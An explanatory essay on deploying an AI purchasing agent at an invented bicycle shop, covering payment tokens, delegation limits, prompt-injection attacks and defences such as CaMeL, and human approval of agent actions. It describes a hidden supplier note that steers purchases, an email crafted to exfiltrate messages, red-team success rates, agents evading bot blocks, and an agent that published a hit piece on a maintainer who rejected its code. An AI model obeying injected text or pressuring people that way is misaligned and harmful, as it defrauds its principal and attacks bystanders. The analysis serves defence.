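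The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, edited by South, is more cautious about what existing standards can do. They work well when the agent and the services it uses belong to one organisation, or when a consumer connects an agent to a service and stays involved. They may not be enough when an agent crosses between organisations, keeps working long after the user has left, or serves several people at once. The invented shop could easily run into the last problem. If the owner can approve a $900 order but the mechanic can't, an agent that takes requests from both has to keep their permissions separate, and South found no popular protocol for shared agents.

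Consent is also less clear with agents. Clicking "buy" in an ordinary app shows what the person agreed to, but an agent that receives a long email thread with the note "sort this out" has to work out how much authority it has been given. South sees this ambiguity as a main reason for new ways of granting access. NIST also warns that an agent asking for more input during a job might request a password. If the owner types it into the chat, they are again sharing a login with the agent.

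### When one agent delegates to another

An AI agent can hand parts of its job to other agents. Suppose the shop's agent gives the price comparison to a second agent and the purchase to a third. The second agent only needs to read web pages, so it should get no means of payment. The third needs a token, valid for perhaps an hour, for one $240 order of chains from supplier B.

Authority should shrink at each step, and an agent should never pass on permission for an action it isn't allowed to take itself. The server that issues tokens is a good place to enforce this, because it can refuse to issue a token that grants more permissions than the one it receives. Telling the first agent to pass on less would be a weaker safeguard, since it would again depend on the model following an instruction.

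Preventing an agent from granting more authority than it has doesn't limit total spending. If an agent that may spend $2,000 a day gives three other agents tokens for $2,000 each, none of them has more authority than the first, but together they can spend $6,000 a day. To prevent this, either the grants must add up to no more than $2,000, or every purchase must count against one shared total. Some owners of Kasbah agents overspent in this way at the 1996 symposium.

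The record also has to cover the whole chain. If supplier B's log lists only the last agent, nobody can trace the order to the shop without asking whoever runs that agent. South warns that agents can create long chains with no clear mechanism for reducing authority along the way, and Darinor says nobody yet enforces the chain. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification still under development that would carry the details of the original authorisation from one step to the next so that each service can check them.

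### Signed permission to pay

A token shows a service what an agent may do there. A payment also involves a bank and a card network, and they need evidence that the customer wanted the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, supplies this evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the customer has authorised. The signature lets others check who signed the statement and whether anyone has altered it.

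As Google first described the protocol, when the customer is there to approve the purchase, the agent fills a cart and the customer signs a cart mandate with the exact items and price. A customer who won't be there signs an intent mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent may complete a purchase that meets them. A separate payment mandate lets the bank and the card network see that an agent took part.

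An intent mandate resembles the form that Kasbah's users filled in. An AI agent may follow its mandate less reliably than Kasbah's agents followed their forms, but the seller or the payment company can check the purchase against the signed conditions and refuse it if it doesn't meet them.

The comparison covers only what the customer wrote down. Suppose the invented shop's owner signs a mandate for chains at no more than $15 each and $300 in total. The purchase the owner regretted, 20 chains from Supplier B at $12 each, cost $240, so it meets both conditions. A limit of ten chains would have stopped it. A mandate is good evidence in a dispute over what the owner authorised, but it doesn't settle who is liable when an agent or a seller ignores it.

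### What a spending cap would cost the invented shop

Suppose the shop's owner replaces the card with a payment token that allows up to $500 an order and $2,000 a day, and expires after 24 hours. The $500 cap is higher than the $300 limit in the written instruction so that the agent can still place a $400 order once the owner has approved it.

An agent that goes badly wrong can spend $20,000 with the card before a payment fails, but only $2,000 with the token if the owner checks the orders before renewing it. The cap should cover the token's whole life, because if the daily total resets at midnight, an agent given a token at noon can spend $2,000 that afternoon and another $2,000 the next morning. If software renews the token every day without anyone checking the orders, the agent can spend $20,000 by the tenth day and $60,000 in 30 days. That is nearly twice the $33,000 monthly limit in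 the owner's instruction, so ordinary code needs to check that limit separately.

The caps also block orders the shop needs. Suppose four of the month's 200 orders are legitimate purchases above $500, such as complete sets of wheels, and the agent needs to place 16 orders of $150 on each of two busy days. The token blocks the four large orders. On each busy day it allows 13 orders, worth $1,950, and blocks the other three. In total, it blocks ten orders that month, or 5 per cent.

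If the owner spends six minutes placing each blocked order by hand, and one minute renewing the token on each of 25 working days, the caps take up 85 minutes a month. At $30 an hour, that is $42.50. The caps reduce the largest possible loss by $18,000, which would cover about 424 months of that expense. They are therefore worth their cost if they would prevent a loss of that size more than once in about 35 years.

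That result depends on what a blocked order costs and how much of the money the shop could recover. If two of the ten delays each cost the shop a $60 repair, the monthly cost rises to about $162 and the break-even becomes once in nine years. If no repairs are lost, but the shop could return most of the goods and lose only a tenth of the money, the break-even is once in three and a half years. The caps still look sensible for a new agent with no record, but less obviously so than in the first calculation.

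The owner can also adjust one cap at a time. Raising the daily cap to $2,500 would let all 16 orders through on a busy day and save about $18 of the owner's time a month, but it would put $500 more at risk. The change is worthwhile unless the owner expects the agent to spend up to the cap more often than about once in 28 months. The owner might reasonably keep the $500 cap on single orders, because it blocks only four orders a month and large purchases should be reviewed anyway.

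### Standards in progress

A shop could not buy all of this ready-made today. Payment companies and cloud services offer some of the pieces, but a token that works the same way at every supplier would require common standards, and NIST's work on them is still at an early stage.

The February 2026 concept paper from Booth and colleagues proposed a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST also ran a separate consultation on the security of AI agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises the responses to that consultation, in which companies such as Okta and Cloudflare wanted agents to have unique credentials, limited permissions and access that can be revoked at machine speed. Respondents broadly agreed that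 NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. On 27 October it published the second post in its series on agents, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, still lists the project as soliciting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, where the February paper used "AI". The centre plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples that companies can copy.

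That guide will first cover agents inside a company, where the same organisation controls both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues left outside agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The guide might help the invented shop's owner manage the agent's access to the stock list, but it would not help supplier B decide whether to trust an order from an agent it has never dealt with.

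## Letting the agent deal with strangers and untrusted content

Supplier B can't easily tell whether to trust an unfamiliar agent, and the invented bicycle shop can't easily tell whether to trust what its own agent reads. The agent's emails, price lists and web pages come from people the owner has never met, any of whom can write something meant to change what the agent does.

### Open environments

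Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much common control there is over the agents. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and agree on its rules. In an open environment, agents meet through public infrastructure such as email and the web, and no central authority governs them all. Anthropic could have halted both sides of a bad deal, but the owner of the invented shop can halt only the shop's side.

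Earlier software agents also worked in open environments. The web bots of the 1990s read pages that anyone could have written, but they extracted very little from them. Suppose the shop's old program read supplier A's prices from a file with one field for the part number and one for the price. If somebody typed an instruction into the price field, the program would have no way to follow it. It would find no number and report an error.

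Careless programmers sometimes let data run as commands. A program that builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types may run part of that text, a flaw called SQL injection. The standard fix is to send the command and the data to the database separately.

Language models have no equally reliable fix. The harness puts the owner's instructions and a supplier's email into the same prompt, and the model processes both as text. Roles that rank the items in a prompt make the model less likely to follow instructions in the email, but it still can.

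### A supplier's email

Suppose supplier D, which is on the invented shop's list of approved suppliers, emails a price list with chains at $16. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, D has added a note for automated buyers, falsely stating that the shop's owner has chosen D as the preferred supplier. When the agent opens the email to find the price, the note enters the prompt too. If the model acts on the note, the agent buys ten chains from D for $160 instead of from supplier A for $150, and the log shows an ordinary order from an approved supplier.

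This is a prompt injection, which security researchers call indirect because supplier D leaves text where the agent will read it instead of instructing the agent directly. The hidden note works by making the agent mistake it for the owner's decision, whereas an advertisement gives the agent a claim to evaluate. If D writes that its chains last longer than anyone else's, the agent can weigh that claim against others, as a human buyer would.

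The same method can do much more damage than a ten-dollar loss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model describes an email with a hidden request to send the last month of internal messages to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and may forward the messages. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot had a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

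Known attacks on real users are still fairly rare. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that the software security organisation OWASP nevertheless still ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. Attacks may become more common, since criminals are now developing tools for indirect injection (Underhill, 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*).

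### How often the attacks work

An attack's success rate means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker had. VentureBeat reports that in one coding test, all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed. When the model instead operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. With 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

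If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some situations are therefore probably much harder to attack than others, just as some tasks are much harder for agents. This means an owner can't work out the risk of repeated attacks from the success rate of a single attempt.

The security firm Gray Swan runs public competitions to hijack agents, and has built a benchmark from the entries. The version Anthropic used in September has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, in which the attacker tries to steal private data, destroy data, take over a system or trigger a payment. Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time with a single attempt, rising to 1.0 per cent when the attacker had 15. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 9.2 per cent against Gemini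 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 per cent against most others.

These rates for Fable 5.1 are low, and Gray Swan measured them without Anthropic's special protections against injection. But even at 0.1 per cent, an attacker who sent a typical attack from this collection to a thousand shops would succeed about once.

Anthropic also reports tests against attackers who adapt. In the coding and screen tests, Gray Swan's attacking software had practised on the same scenarios it later attacked, which real attackers usually can't do. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The main safeguard is a set of probes that check what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test also used a second layer that can block a dangerous action before it is carried out.

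| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

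Much of the weakness in coding came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which can receive requests that Fable 5.1's safety filters flag as looking like hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Passing requests to the older model as a safeguard had exposed users to these attacks. Buyers also can't assume that the model named on a product handles every step of a job.

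The more capable model is not always the safer one. Claude Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Fable 5.1, resisted the browser attacks better when both ran without safeguards. The attacks had a success rate of 0.28 per cent against Sonnet 5.

Perfect scores also need careful interpretation. If no attack succeeds in 110 scenarios, the true success rate could still be nearly 3 per cent by the 3/n rule, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks. They are not, because Anthropic generated the attacks against an older model. Results can also change when the attacks do. When Claude Opus 5 was released, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In September the figure was 4.8 per cent, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and changed some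 of the test conditions.

Cross reports that OpenAI puts GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 97.13 per cent against indirect injection, the kind of attack supplier D would use, and 99.99 per cent against direct attempts to override its instructions. That is a 2.87 per cent failure rate for indirect injection. The figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's because the tests differ, but the gap between OpenAI's two figures shows that the model has more trouble with text that arrives in the middle of a job than with a user who openly asks it to break a rule.

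Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the numbers for 5.1 will soon be out of date. An owner comparing products should check the same details in any newer results: who designed the attacks, how many attempts the attackers had, and whether the tested safeguards are switched on in the product.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Training and probes try to make an attack fail. Another approach assumes that some attacks will succeed and restricts what the attacker gains.

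Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, warns against giving an agent what he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who wants to steal data needs all three, because the agent must read the attacker's instructions, get the data and send it out. Removing any one of them blocks the theft.

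In the invented shop, the owner could give one agent the supplier emails but no customer records, and another agent the customer records but no outside text. This is less convenient, because if a supplier needs a customer's details to settle a warranty claim, a person has to find them and pass them on. Cutting off outward communication is also difficult. An agent without email can still leak data by opening a web page, because the page's address goes to whoever runs the site and can contain the stolen text.

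Avoiding the trifecta would not stop supplier D, because its hidden note can work on any agent that reads it and has a payment card. For purchases, the owner needs limits that ordinary code can enforce, such as a maximum price for each part. A limit of $15 a chain would have blocked the order from D, though it would also block legitimate orders if prices generally rose above $15.

A more ambitious design separates the part of the agent that plans from the part that reads untrusted content. Debenedetti and colleagues built one such system, CaMeL, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In the invented shop, it would work roughly like this.

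1. A planning model sees the owner's request but no supplier emails. It writes a short program: get the price of a chain from each approved supplier, pick the lowest, and order ten.
2. A second model reads each email. It has no tools, and all it can return is the price.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before any action with outside effects, the software checks that the data may go there. A price from supplier D's email may enter the comparison, for example, but a customer's address may not go to supplier D.

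The planner no longer reads the hidden note, so supplier D can't add a step to the plan. D can still lie about the price, so the software has to compare the quoted price with the amount at checkout.

This design makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected system. The tasks it fails tend to be ones where the agent has to change its plan because of something it reads. If supplier A emails to say it has discontinued the chain and recommends a replacement, the planner never sees the recommendation, and the job goes back to the owner. CaMeL also needs someone to write rules about which data may go where. A business with a few repetitive jobs can probably manage that, but it would be tedious for a person who uses an agent for something different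 every day.

Losing some flexibility is worthwhile for a job as routine as ordering chains, but for open-ended web research, the design removes much of what makes an AI agent better than a script.

### Is prompt injection solvable?

OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In the September tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 7 of 110 browser scenarios without safeguards and in none with them. The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers, based on 129 test scenarios in which no attack succeeded, is therefore too strong, at least for the model itself. But attacks are now much harder to carry out than a year ago. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, 1.4 per cent of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 got past the best safeguards then available.

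More training may not close the gap by itself. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks can consist mostly of one attack in thousands of versions, so adding to it may teach the model very little about new attacks.

The pessimists have the better argument about making models resist prompt injection, because an attacker can keep inventing text and a developer can never test all of it. Particular harms are easier to prevent. An agent that has never had access to the customer list can't email it, even if prompt injection is never solved. It is unclear how much an agent can still do once its owner has blocked enough of the ways it could cause harm.

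### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. Binance says they used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and then one of its own internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports that the operation began in June. The hackers, whom the newspaper identifies as North Korean, used the interview and software hidden in an advertisement to compromise two engineers' computers. On 20 October they used the AI tool to help them reach two more engineers' computers. They eventually drained the money through a third engineer's machine.

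Commentators disagree about how much AI had to do with the Binance theft. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reports Eric Schiffer's view that the theft signals a coming wave of AI hacking. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blames employees who were "vibe coding", or letting AI write software with little checking. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that what was new was the victim's AI, not the attacker's. The rest of the attack used a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, none of which, Segal said, required a model.

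Segal's reading fits the published steps best. Schiffer's warning appeared on 30 October, four days before Binance explained what had happened. Segal has a commercial interest in fake interviews, since Cybore sells a system that detects suspicious activity in video calls, but his main advice, to run a stranger's code on a disposable virtual machine and never on a work computer, costs nothing. The other steps needed no AI, but his argument doesn't settle whether the thieves could have reached the two extra computers without the tool.

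Segal also did not say how the attackers controlled the agent. They may have planted text for it to read or given it orders from an engineer's account. The danger to the principal is similar, because whoever controls an agent gets its access. In the invented shop, someone who broke into the mechanic's email could openly tell the agent what to buy, and a probe for injected text would not detect the orders. Only the limits on the agent's token and card would still work.

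Binance afterwards rebuilt the affected systems and retired the engineers' credentials, according to Cabral's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026).

### May an agent enter a website as its user?

Strangers pose risks to the agent, but they also have reasons to worry about it, starting with the owners of the websites it visits.

A site owner can post a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone. The convention dates from 1994 and relies on cooperation, because the file can't block anyone. The AI Agent Index found that browser agents often ignore it and that some builders design their agents to get past systems that block bots. The companies argue that the agent acts for a user, who is free to visit the site. Site owners can't verify which agent is visiting or control what it does. Of the 30 agents in the index, only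 ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically so that a site could confirm where they came from.

Courts faced a version of this dispute with earlier software agents. In 2000 a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge, an auction comparison site, to stop sending automated programs to eBay without permission. Bidder's Edge used the programs to copy listings in bulk for its own site. An AI agent can instead log in to one customer's account and buy one item, which looks much more like what the customer would have done by hand.

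Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting over Perplexity's browser assistant, Comet, which can shop on Amazon for its users. The public dispute began in November 2025 (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon sued, accusing Perplexity of disguising Comet as an ordinary browser, and won a preliminary injunction that barred Comet from buying on Amazon while the case continued.

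The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August 2026. It thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Comet had "accessed" Amazon's servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site. The judges added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). Rijo (2026) explains the consequences for retailers in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

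Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so Comet can keep shopping on Amazon for now. The appeal was only about the preliminary ban, so the court did not finally decide whether Perplexity broke the law.

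Perplexity's case is easy to sympathise with. People already use browsers, password managers and screen readers to visit shops, and few people think the makers of those tools need the shop's consent. A retailer that could exclude any assistant it disliked could also exclude those that find a better price elsewhere or skip its advertisements.

Amazon has more at stake than its advertising. When an agent misreads a page, the retailer has to handle the resulting returns and complaints. An agent that obeys a prompt injection while logged in puts the customer's account at risk, and the retailer may get the blame. Agents also add traffic. If the invented shop's agent opens ten supplier pages for each of its 200 monthly orders, it opens 2,000 pages a month, probably far more than the owner would have viewed.

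Much of the dispute comes from confusing a retailer's wish to have agents identify themselves with a wish to keep them out. Asking agents to identify themselves is hard to refuse on the merits, because a shop that knows it is dealing with an agent can slow it down, ask for an extra confirmation or investigate a strange order. But an agent that identifies itself is also easy to block, so builders have a reason to disguise their agents as long as they expect sites to exclude them. A rule that protected identified agents from blanket bans would remove that reason, though retailers would want something in return, such as limits on traffic.

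The ruling is of limited help to the invented shop. A finding that an agent is not a hacker doesn't oblige a supplier to keep a customer, so Supplier B could still close the shop's account if it dislikes automated orders.

### An attack from an agent with no known owner

Some third parties that agents deal with are not businesses seeking customers. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a free library that programmers use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the maintainers want a human to understand each contribution. The agent then looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

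In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes how an agent publicly attacked his character after he turned down a piece of code, as maintainers do every day. The attack, which future employers or their AI tools might find, troubled him more as pressure than as an insult. The agent later posted an apology, but Shambaugh could not find out who was running it. It used OpenClaw, free software that people can run on their own computers, so no company could switch it off.

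The owner eventually contacted him anonymously, described the project as a social experiment and denied having ordered the post. The owner said the agent had standing instructions to hold strong opinions and to push back against people who tried to intimidate it. If so, a vague instruction about personality and an ordinary refusal were enough to lead to the post, without anyone hacking the agent.

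That account is hard to check. An anonymous owner has good reason to blame the agent, and a person could have requested or edited the post. The case is therefore weak evidence about how often agents attack people on their own initiative. It is much better evidence about accountability, because in either case Shambaugh had nobody to send his complaint to.

People have anonymously run spam bots for decades, and their victims couldn't find them either. But a spam bot sends text that somebody wrote beforehand, usually the same text to everyone. This agent researched one man's work and wrote an attack on him by name, with almost no effort from its owner. A volunteer who rejects several contributions from agents each week could face several such attacks.

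### What the owner should settle beforehand

The owner of the invented shop can limit which strangers the agent deals with. The agent mainly needs to read price pages, stock information and order confirmations from approved suppliers, not product reviews or forums, where anyone can write. This restriction reduces the number of people who can reach the agent, but it doesn't make the remaining text safe, because an approved supplier's website may also carry reviews, and supplier D was itself on the approved list. If an email gives new bank details, the payment software should refuse the new payee, whatever the agent has read.

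The owner can similarly limit whom the agent contacts. The mail software can let the agent write freely to approved suppliers and hold every other message as a draft for the owner to check. If the agent wants to write to six new addresses a month and each draft takes two minutes to check, the limit costs the owner 12 minutes a month, or $6 at $30 an hour, which is cheap protection against a leaked customer list. Requiring the same approval for publishing would have given MJ Rathbun's owner a chance to read the blog post before anyone else did. An agent that orders bicycle parts doesn't need to post publicly, so it should have no permission to do so.

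The last decision is whether the agent says that it is an agent, though suppliers will often guess anyway. Disclosure carries a commercial risk, because a supplier who knows that software is reading may write hidden notes for it or test how high a price it will accept. But suppliers who believe a person is writing may rely on false statements, like the Project Deal agent's excuse about moving house, and will be angrier when they find out.

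A short signature on every message would be enough if it identified the sender as the shop's automated ordering agent, stated that the shop is responsible for the agent's orders, and included the owner's telephone number. The telephone number is the most important part. Shambaugh already knew he was dealing with an AI, so being told that would not have helped him.

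## Supervising the agent while it works

The invented bicycle shop's limits can stop the agent from spending $20,000 but not from buying the wrong brake pads from an approved supplier, so somebody has to notice that kind of mistake. The shop's old program needed little supervision because its one rule made it predictable. The AI agent makes about 4,000 tool calls a month, and any of them may involve a new decision.

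The owner can approve every action, approve only some, watch and interrupt, check the work afterwards, or have another AI system watch and raise an alert. Most of the evidence about these methods comes from programmers, who were the first to use AI agents heavily.

### Approving every action

If an agent must ask before each action, a person gets a chance to stop any mistake before it takes effect. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, worked this way by default until August 2026.

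Users accept nearly all permission prompts. The rate was 93 per cent according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and 97 per cent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because if one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer still approves 99 per cent. To test whether people read the prompts, someone has to include a bad request on purpose and see whether they reject it.

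Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people doing real work may catch more than the overall rate suggests. Low stakes can't explain the decline, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

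People outside the software industry did better in a shorter test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who were asked to approve or block every action blocked about 60 per cent of these seven. Some of their approvals were reasonable, such as letting the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 did. They spent 142 seconds on the prompts, or about 8 seconds per prompt.

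Security researchers call the decline in attention "approval fatigue". *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true figures are probably worse.

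Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't always reveal what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

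### Approving only some actions

Yan tested whether fewer prompts would let people give each one more attention. In this test, 35 other participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 11, but these participants blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions.

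The participants who set rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when the prompts came. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected, though Yan did not test that. In a third group, an AI model screened the actions first and referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who still approved 46 per cent. Picking out the right actions for review therefore does not ensure that people will reject them. The comparison with the rules group is slightly weakened because Yan assigned all the late recruits to that group instead of randomising them.

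Programmers who write their own rules for which commands an agent may run often make them too broad. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let the Codex agent run any command beginning with "python", a rule that covers almost anything a programmer could write.

The content of approval prompts seems to matter more than their number. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but they show that people do read plans. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who inspected line-by-line displays of changed code were also less likely to approve several kinds of risky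 action. An approval request in the invented shop should therefore show the part, the quantity, the price and the last price paid, because the owner can't judge an order from "Submit order form?" alone.

### Watching and interrupting

A person can also let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people do this, using records of millions of interactions. The records from Claude Code, a single product, covered complete sessions. Those from Anthropic's programming interface, on which other companies build their agents, covered a wider range of uses, but Anthropic could analyse them only one tool call at a time.

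Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

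The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its programming interface. Of these, 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. A person seemed to be involved in 67 per cent of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87 per cent on the simplest.

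Claude classified the calls behind these percentages, and when staff checked its answers, they found that it had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, a customer may have reviewed the work later, outside the records. The data cover one company's models, nearly half the sampled calls were for software engineering, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests. The 0.8 per cent figure is a share of calls rather than jobs. In the invented shop, only one of the 20 calls in an order makes the payment, so 95 per cent of the agent's calls would look harmless even if every order were wrong.

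Later data show agents running for longer and in greater numbers. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports that the longest 0.1 per cent of runs now last more than an hour and that over 80 per cent of long turns have little supervision. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that in June more than 10 per cent of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Among OpenAI's staff, 28.6 per cent ran five or more. Employees at the 99th percentile accumulated about 71 hours of agent work in an average day, more than any one person could watch.

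### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can also interrupt itself. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13 per cent) and getting approval before acting (11 per cent). People interrupted mainly to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent).

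A question from the agent takes little of the owner's attention and can arrive before any harm is done, but it helps only if the agent knows that it is unsure. Misunderstanding the task was the most common reason for intervening in the survey by Wu and colleagues, chosen by 65 per cent of developers, and an agent that has misunderstood its task is least likely to know that it should stop. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

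### What happened to people who watched machines

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the difficulty of supervising automated systems long before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considered operators in factories and on flight decks whose job had changed from controlling a process to checking that a computer controlled it properly. Designers thought people were unreliable, so they automated whatever they could and left people the tasks they did not know how to automate.

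The first problem is that people cannot stay attentive for long when little is happening. Bainbridge, citing older experiments on vigilance, wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display that rarely changes for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. By this standard, Claude Code's longest turns last longer than a person can watch them.

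Operators who only monitor an automated plant get out of practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. They also lose track of the plant's current state. Some manual operators came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called to an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge called the resulting job "very boring but very responsible", and the person doing it may be blamed for failures they had little chance of preventing.

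A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people using an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure.

An agent that orders bicycle parts is easier to supervise than a chemical plant or an aircraft in that its owner can pause an order for a day to find out what happened. But its mistakes are harder to detect automatically. Bainbridge recommended alarms that sound when a measurement leaves its permitted range, which suits a plant because its temperature and pressure have known ranges. Software can check an order's price against a limit, but no instrument measures whether the order was sensible.

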